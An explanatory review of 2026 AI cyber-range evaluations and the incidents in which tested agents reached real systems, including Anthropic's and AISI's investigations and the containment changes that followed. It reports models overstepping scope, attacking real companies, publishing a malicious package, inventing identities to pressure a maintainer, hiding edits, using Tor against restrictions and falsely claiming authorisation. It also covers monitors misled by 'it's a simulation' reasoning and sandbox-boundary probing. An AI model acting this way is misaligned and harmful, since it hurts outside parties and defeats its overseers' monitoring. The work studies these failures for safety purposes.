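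*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other ways in which Zero Energy differed from a real company. The range had no cloud services, no users and none of the forgotten accounts and old machines that accumulate over the years. Without that clutter, the models had less to search through but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit. The software dated from before September 2026. The builders had also switched off a Windows protection that uses virtualisation to isolate stored credentials, because it worked badly with nested virtual machines. AISI had chosen nested machines so that it could include realistic Windows systems, but switching off the protection made those systems slightly less realistic.

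A misconfigured router mattered more, because it let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over any of the outer machines. The models still had no passwords, but AISI treats the result as one for an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy therefore shows that these models can take over a hardened network from within, but it is weak evidence about whether they can get in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

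AISI kept the range off the internet throughout. It also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what OpenAI lets ordinary customers do with them. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the models' ability, because a better prompt, a larger budget or human help might have made them faster.

### Eight ranges with decoys and some defences

AISI does not publish its ranges, so other researchers can't check its scores or run their own agents on the same networks. Liu and colleagues released AgentCyberRange so that researchers could test agents on a shared set of ranges and check each other's results. Its eight ranges contain 156 internal hosts, of which 43 are part of attack chains and 113 are decoys. A separate set of tasks covers 110 vulnerabilities, 18 of them not previously public, in 15 web applications.

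The test software gives every agent the same prompt and limits, deploys a fresh copy of the network for each run and cleans up afterwards. It checks success by looking for markers on each host, some of which require full control of the machine to reach. It also records why a run ended, so that a login failure or timeout isn't mistaken for a lack of skill. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had seen such failures on the commercial Dante network, where 8 of 10 runs with one model ended early because connections dropped or tools hung.

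Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and agent software, allowing each attempt on the ranges up to 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5 did best, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15%, excluding 12 runs in which it refused to attack. When the researchers described the network and named its weaknesses, GPT-5.5's figure rose to 46.3%.

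GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but that is the share of runs that completed a single long attack, while the other, similar percentage is the share of many smaller goals achieved. The time limits also differed, and two hours is very little for a network of 20 machines.

The agents' failures resembled those of an inexperienced human attacker. They wasted many steps on machines without weaknesses. In one range, they took over the server that ran the company's wiki but didn't search the wiki properly, so they missed the passwords for the code repository. A CTF challenge would have ended when they took over the server. The same agent could do well in one attempt and badly in the next. In one run, GPT-5.5 used a standard tool against a service and failed, but in another it wrote its own program and succeeded.

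Some ranges included antivirus software, honeypots (decoy services that raise an alarm when anyone touches them) and a defending AI agent that reacted to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, the attacking agents could often alter the file and regain access. But they kept setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs, so a human security team would have had plenty of chances to notice them.

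These observations show that agents can adapt to simple defences, but not how much the defences reduced the agents' success. The defended ranges had different layouts and weaknesses from the undefended ones, so a lower score on one could have several causes. To isolate the effect, researchers need to run the same attack on the same network with and without a defender.

### The same networks with and without a defender

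Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI agents as both attackers and defenders in cyber ranges. They call such a range a dynamic cyber range because the network changes even when the attacker does nothing. For most of their experiments, they added defenders to MHBench, an open platform with networks of 2 to 30 hosts. They then used two commercial scenarios from the company CYBER RANGES.

| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange | Dynamic cyber ranges |
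|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | About 20 | 156 across eight ranges | 6 and 30 on MHBench; 16 and about 20 on the commercial ranges |
| Construction | One planted chain of 32 steps | Attack chains among many decoys | Existing ranges with AI defenders added |
| Scoring | Steps completed | Markers on each host | Flags taken, or hosts fully controlled |
| Limit for each attempt | 100 million tokens | 500 steps and two hours | One hour on MHBench; none on the commercial ranges |
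| Active defender | No | In some ranges | Yes, compared with none |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. A defending agent could read logs, change passwords, stop programs, add firewall rules and cut off machines. The comparisons covered three defensive arrangements: one agent on a single important machine, a separate agent on every machine, and one agent with full control over the whole network.

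| Defence | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Flags taken, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The share of flags taken on the larger network fell from 67% to 0%, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in their introduction that it fell from 100% to 0% on both networks. Even without a defender, the attacker never reached the last ten flags on the larger network. The researchers also count those ten as flags the defence saved, so a defender on a database that the attacker never reached appears to have been 33% successful.

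A defender placed on one machine achieved little because the attacker could use others. The smaller network had two web servers with the same flaw, and when the defender secured one within five minutes, the attacker used the other. The larger network had ten such servers. With one placement of the defender, the attacker took 21 flags, one more than it had with no defence, so at least some of the differences between these runs must be due to chance.

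#### How the complete defences worked

The defenders got perfect scores on the 30-host network by setting every machine's firewall to refuse connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable. This stopped the attacker, but it would also have cut off the company's employees and customers. An agent that did this at Tarnbeck would disrupt deliveries about as badly as an intruder could. Dispatchers could not open the delivery schedule, and nobody could log in because the domain controller would refuse connections from their computers.

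DEF CON's 2013 contest and the Cyber Grand Challenge had discouraged teams from blocking everyone by deducting points when a service was unavailable. MHBench counted only flags, so defenders lost no points for doing this. A checker that regularly logged in to each service as an employee would have shown how much of the protection came from disconnecting services rather than securing them.

A second difficulty is that the defenders won mainly by closing the weaknesses before the attack had got far. The central agent finished securing the smaller network within three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to take its first flag there and 22 on the larger network. Closing weaknesses is useful, but a company would do it before an intruder arrives, and it is little evidence of whether an agent can spot an intruder among ordinary activity and remove them. The defenders also began with a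 map of the network and every administrator's password, while the attacker had to discover the layout. Real defenders usually have that advantage too, though few know their own network this well.

The thirty lost flags are also weaker evidence than they appear, because one set of firewall rules protected all of them and their outcomes were therefore not independent. The researchers give only one result for each combination of network, model and arrangement, and another run might have gone the other way if the defender had been slower to start.

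The comparison does support the conclusion that a central agent costs less. On the larger network, thirty separate Opus agents cost $63 and one central agent cost $1.31, and both setups kept every flag. The central agent could apply the same rules everywhere at once. It also needed full control of all the machines, so an attacker who took over that agent would control the network.

#### Harder tests for the defender

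The commercial scenarios had no session limit. They were also more like an organisation after a break-in, with machines that contained traces of an earlier intruder, including malware. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker began.

In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 hosts when nobody defended them and none when an agent did. In a scenario based on a technology company, the attacker took 45% fewer hosts and progressed about three times more slowly when Opus 4.6 was defending.

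On the technology company's network, the smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as it took with no defender. The smaller model would have ranked first on a test that scored defenders by how soon they raised an alarm. On MHBench, where a defender could succeed by closing everything, neither model had lost a flag when it defended every machine.

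Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and three work for CYBER RANGES. They reported the small model's failure plainly, but both companies would benefit if testers came to see ranges with AI defenders as necessary.

#### Would defended ranges stay difficult?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a fixed network gets easier as attackers improve, whereas a defending agent can improve along with them because both can use the same new models. Zero Energy illustrates the problem they hope to solve. AISI spent five months on the range, which now distinguishes between the two best models only by time and cost.

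But if the defender also improves, it is harder to measure how much attackers have improved. Suppose an agent reaches Tarnbeck's customer database in half its attempts in March, and a newer agent does the same in September against a newer defender. The scores would be the same even if the newer agent were much better. Testers could keep the March defender for comparison and also test against the September one, but they would need twice as many runs. They would probably need even more, because a defender based on a language model behaves differently each time, which makes the results vary more.

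Improvements also may not help attackers and defenders equally. A defender has to keep the company running while protecting every route an attacker could take, since the attacker needs only one. But a defender can patch a flaw once for the whole network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no significant difference between attacking and defending agents in attack-and-defence contests. This is some evidence of balance, but those contests involve only a few services and no employees who rely on them.

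A simpler test is to install realistic monitoring and record the alerts without letting anyone respond. Ghanem wanted monitoring in AISI's ranges partly because defenders can also learn from the records what an AI intruder looks like. Testers could report how far each attack had got when it set off its first serious alert. They could not tell what would have happened next if defenders had responded, much as the recorded traffic of 1998 could not show how an attacker would react to a detector. An agent that loses its first foothold may give up or switch to a slower, quieter method that it had no reason to use before.

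RAND's researchers also want evaluators to include active defenders, but acknowledge that this would be much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Weak defenders would make every attacker look strong. Human exercises had the equivalent problem when the red team had too little time or too few tools, which made ordinary defences look good.

So far, the strongest attackers and active defenders have been tested in separate experiments. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included active defenders but used Opus 4.6, which averaged half the steps on The Last Ones. The Astra models completed Zero Energy in every run that finished, but there software blocked suspicious programs and no person or agent investigated alerts. A model that spends 15 hours experimenting on hardened services might give a security team many chances to catch it. It might also learn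 to evade the team, though it has no reason to try on a range without responders.

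## Agents under test reach real systems, 2026

AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, but several other tests in 2026 were connected to it, and their agents attacked real organisations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that three companies were affected.

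Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures: breakouts, accidental connections like those at Meta and Anthropic, and AISI's decision to give its agents internet access. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Anthropic's and AISI's accounts also show how ordinary features of a range, such as an invented company name, led agents towards real targets.

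### Four faults in Irregular's challenges

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. All three happened in CTF challenges from Irregular, the testing company behind CyScenarioBench. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

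In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that this wider search found no further cases as serious. The four incidents spanned seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

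| Model | Fault in the challenge | What the model did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real domain | Took credentials and user records from a company; deleted a user account in one run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional document named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 systems installed |
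| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's information |

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its fictional target without finding the flag, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company with the same name. The organisers of the 2008 iCTF contest had made the same naming mistake with Softerror.com, but their closed network kept it harmless. In another test by Irregular, an OpenAI model also attacked a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, according to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, by OpenAI (2026).

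The document that Mythos 5 found contained instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public repository for Python software, but nobody had registered the package's name. Anthropic thinks registering it may have been the intended solution, and the model could have done so without harming anyone if the range had included a copy of PyPI. Instead, the model published the package on the real PyPI, where anyone could install it for just under an hour. Fifteen systems did, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. A live connection would create the same risk at Tarnbeck's build server.

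Midway through the task, the test software automatically switched off the research model's target machine. The model searched for the machine, found neighbouring addresses and took them for targets set up for other contestants. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

The early Opus 4.6 made the target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four cases, largely because of these attempts to stop.

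On a network with no route out, each of these faults would at worst have spoiled a run.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The models had misjudged their environment, arguably with good reason, since the prompt ruled out internet access. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being asked.

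By September, Anthropic had decided that it had trusted the models' written reasoning too much. It now described two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively in ways that let it continue, and recklessness, in which it continues a task even though this could do harm.

Early in its test run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and unacceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

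This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies didn't have the prompt that ruled out internet access, and the model could reasonably let that statement influence how it read ambiguous output. Other results are harder to excuse. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked about harm to real systems, the model sometimes admitted there was a small chance of it. Asked why it was then continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to being certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. It admitted possible harm more often, 27% of the time instead of 13%, when told that nobody running the test would read the answer.

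The research model also looked worse on closer study. Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it had recognised the real company, letting it take up to ten more actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The restraint that had encouraged Anthropic in July may have been luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still stop eventually.

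Opus 4.7 instead wrote that the website and its users were real, but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In 75% of its answers to follow-up questions, it said that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation, the model always answered that nobody had.

In September, Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network. The operational explanation therefore still accounts for how the models got out, but it no longer excuses what they did afterward.

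### AISI connects its agents on purpose

AISI's incident occurred while it was comparing an existing range with a new one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block attacks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs.

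| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The project was unrelated to the range, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which describes it as a mistaken target that the agent found by searching the open internet for keywords.

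In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt contributed to this by leading the agent to believe mistakenly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But AISI notes that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The connection also meant that the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. Reverting every virtual machine in the range would not have removed any of this, because it was on somebody else's servers. The difference between 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 is therefore only a rough guide to how the two models compare. Anthropic's tests may have had a similar problem, since Opus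 4.7 found accounts on the real company's site that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

AISI discovered the incident when its general security monitoring noticed data leaving through Tor, the anonymity network, which the agent was using to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. It had some warning, having reported in a 21 July post that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI acknowledges that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

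Willison was not surprised that agents attacked real targets after AISI had given them internet access and removed the filters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point to Scientific American: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried about the models, because agents from several developers had taken routes that nobody had authorised. Mitchell's point accounts well for an agent that scans the wrong machine, but less well for one that invents people to deceive a stranger, which is not a normal step in solving a CTF challenge.

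### What the prompt said about scope

AISI and OpenAI emphasise different parts of the instructions. AISI writes that it did not specifically tell the agent to avoid manipulating people or using the open internet in its attack, and that it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A reader could easily conclude that the agents had no scope at all.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain what the agents could and could not do with their internet access.

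Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that the prompt set limits but left a gap. A professional red team with a list of permitted networks would treat all others as forbidden. Permission to use the internet blurs that rule, because downloading a tool requires contacting a system that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions fell partly in this grey area. For example, it registered accounts with outside services and used one of them to make a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet. That server also held attack code intended for the range, which is harder to defend. An attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's project is well outside any plausible reading of the prompt.

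The agents in Irregular's challenges had less guidance. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were permitted or forbidden, and they contained false information about the internet. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

### Why a realistic range makes the real internet look fake

Range builders have worked since 1998 to make replicas that attackers can't distinguish from real networks. If they succeed, an agent can't judge whether a target is real by how convincing it looks. Anthropic made this point in July in defence of its models.

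The more realistic a replica is, the weaker an agent's evidence that it has reached a real system. Suppose an agent at Tarnbeck reads in its prompt that the network is sealed, and therefore puts the chance that a website is real at 1%. It then finds a clue that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. By Bayes' theorem, the chance rises to about 17%, and a second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80%. If the replica is so good that each clue is only twice as likely on the real internet, the agent needs seven independent clues to get past 50%.

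An agent that discounts one odd detail may therefore be reasoning properly. But Mythos 5 continued for more than 1,800 actions, nearly all of them after it had reached the internet, and it became less likely to acknowledge possible effects on real systems when it should have become more likely to. It acknowledged them in up to 88% of replayed questions shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, but in only about 15% by action 250. A careful agent would also stop at a 17% chance of attacking a stranger rather than wait for the chance to reach 50%.

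Some clues misled even an agent that looked for them. Checking certificates is a sensible test, since a replica internet's certificates come from an invented authority. Mythos 5 checked them, but it didn't recognise the genuine authorities and took this as a sign of a simulation. It also treated the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look wrong to it.

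The research model put more effort into the question, spending about 50,000 tokens on tests. It found that a certificate exactly matched the genuine one. But some replies arrived implausibly fast and a well-known public file store was missing, so it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

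Training may encourage models to mistake real systems for simulations. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Anthropic also found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless acts on the grounds that a website was fake. Before release, Anthropic had dropped some exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate barrier, partly because of weak evidence that they made it lazy. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake.

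The false belief can also mislead whoever monitors the agent. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the monitor concluded from the written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Replaying the incidents

To find out what would have changed the models' behaviour, Anthropic edited the transcripts just before an important decision and let the model continue from there many times.

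| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never used the original route to upload; looked for a simulated way in 22% |
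| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100%, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the domain belonged to an established business | Acted against the site in 67%, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Acted against the site in 23%, mostly by reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Stopped in 100% |

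Hints about whether the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, but explicit statements about the target or about permission had a large effect. This is useful to anyone writing a test's scope, because an agent that keeps to a list of permitted systems doesn't have to work out whether other systems are real.

However, the effect of a reminder faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the hosts, services and accounts named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. By the end of a run like this one, a scope at the top of the prompt would be more than a thousand turns back. The replays exaggerate the problem somewhat because they began mid-attack, and an agent that had read the scope at the outset might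 never have started one.

Letting the research model give up also worked. Anthropic added an instruction saying the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every replay, the model then quit within four turns of losing its target.

AISI ran its own experiments in simulated copies of the original evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated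 person did not lower the rate of attacks.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line ended the PyPI upload, but the experiments differed in several ways. Anthropic's line was part of the output the model had just received, where reminders have the most effect, and it described a computer rather than a person. Even then, the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The safest reading is that telling Mythos 5 the target is real can stop it in some circumstances, but not reliably in all of them.

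### Simulated tests of newer models

Anthropic also built new simulations in which an AI model generated the environment and the agent started from scratch. In one, the agent could solve a CTF challenge only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

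A second simulation gave agents ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst of its models in this simulation, but it reports a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

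AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way before its release. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole evaluation, so no action could affect a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 28 September 2026). AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created false identities and submitted malicious code, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

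That result counts against the idea that newer models behave better, which Anthropic's figures might suggest. But the 29.2% figure and Mythos 5's 82% come from different scenarios and count different acts, so they don't show that Astra is safer than Mythos 5.

### What a simulation cannot settle

The models that took the internet for a simulation during the real incidents were wrong, but a model that reaches the same conclusion in a replay is right. In every run of Anthropic's simulated CTF challenge that included a severely harmful action, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. In 24% of those runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors, and it was right about the people.

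The testers may have caused some of the models' suspicion, because language models wrote the messages from supposed humans and an agent may recognise the style. Real test environments also leak information. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

Suspicion can also make a model attack more, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less, because it thinks someone is grading it. The same attack rate in simulated runs, say 30%, is therefore consistent with different rates on the real internet. If the model attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation, and can recognise the real internet, its real rate will be close to zero. If it mistakes the real internet for a simulation as often as it recognises an actual simulation, the rate will be about 30%.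 If it was holding back in the simulated runs because it suspected a test, the rate could be higher.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models attack less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic credits improved training and has some evidence, since a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises in respecting limits showed less biased reasoning. AISI observed that the newer models attacked less in its replays but also remarked more often that they were being tested. Improved training and awareness of being tested could each be part of the explanation.

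A direct test of whether the agents would attack strangers would require releasing them onto the real internet, which no responsible tester would do. The incidents are the closest thing to such a test, but they involved few models, faulty prompts and no control group.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. The July incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 justified its behaviour with the same claim when it was false. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

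## How AI testers rebuilt their ranges, and what older practice offers them

After the July incidents, AISI and Anthropic paused their riskiest cyber tests, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier training. All three have since resumed at least part of this work under stricter rules.

### What changed between August and November

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished. A classifier now checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

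Most of the July trouble had occurred on other organisations' systems, so Anthropic also asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The partner verifies this before every evaluation.
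- Before the evaluation, the model under test looks for holes in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, and the model has orders to stop and report if it gets out.
- The partner confirms that each challenge can be solved.
- The prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and phrases them as instructions. An instruction not to use the internet still holds if somebody has left a connection open. A statement that there is no internet becomes false, as it did in July.
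- A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes outside it.

Anthropic later restricted its own tests further by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Southern also reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

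AISI had promised three changes before it would resume its highest-risk tests: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tasks and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and can resume most of its evaluations. AISI calls this a first phase. It was already working on containment before the July incident. In March it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers, and in early July it published an exercise that used AI models to find configuration mistakes in its research platform. In the July incident, however, the agents did not have to break out, because AISI had given them internet access.

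OpenAI made the largest change. In October it removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, citing the limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet itself, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" behind several layers of isolation, for evaluation as well as training. OpenAI had its strongest models attack those layers, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. DETER's operators had similarly learned, when a red team from Sandia tested their network, that a design that looks sealed on paper needs to be tested by attackers.

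OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every job in which a model used tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators with more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing required during development at 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes sandboxes the main protection during research. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI relies on alignment tests and close monitoring.

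The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The guidance covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

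### The dispute over connection

Technology companies have kept their sandboxes off the internet for a generation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Some testers now want to connect them to the internet with controls in place.

Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, argues that a test has to come as close as possible to the threat it is meant to measure. Real attackers use the internet to look up newly disclosed flaws, download tools and read the manuals of unfamiliar programs. A model that can't complete an attack in a sealed test because it lacks these resources could be judged safe and released, then succeed when used by a criminal who has them. That mistake could hurt far more people than a badly contained test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives an example in which the model helps a malicious employee, who would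 certainly have a browser, get into a company's production database.

This argument is sound, but there is little evidence of how much a sealed test misses. Neither Lahav nor Irregular gives scores for the same model on the same challenge with and without internet access. The best available result suggests that a sealed test may miss little, since GPT-6.2 Astra completed the sealed Zero Energy range in all 12 runs and built or repaired the tools it needed. Internet access may matter more for weaker models, which depend on finding exploits that others have written.

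Another argument for connected tests is that they revealed something important, that an agent would deceive a stranger to plant malicious code. But AISI found this by accident and to the stranger's detriment, and it has since produced similar behaviour in simulations. Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber told Claims Journal that models are already being tested on the internet and that the damage is done, which may be true but doesn't justify more such tests.

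The first reason to seal a test range is to protect people outside it, who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's models compromised four services after getting past restrictions meant to keep them offline. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who concludes that testers need a true air gap, meaning dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. Accenture sells security services, and another company quoted in favour of safe test environments runs a centre where customers can test AI models, so both have a commercial interest. Irregular has an opposing interest, because strict isolation would make its tests slower and harder to build.

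The evidence favours sealing ranges off from the internet. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it runs thousands of simulations before each release. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. At AISI, where the internet was open by design, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Some incidents may also remain undiscovered, as Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne suggested to Claims Journal. Anthropic missed one incident in its first search.

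Internet access can also distort the measurement it is meant to improve. On the commercial Dante range, an agent looked up published solutions, and in AISI's runs some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left on GitHub. The internet also changes daily, so two models tested a month apart face different conditions.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do. If that's right, it is a bigger problem for a connected range, where detection is the main protection, than for a sealed one, where detection backs up the isolation.

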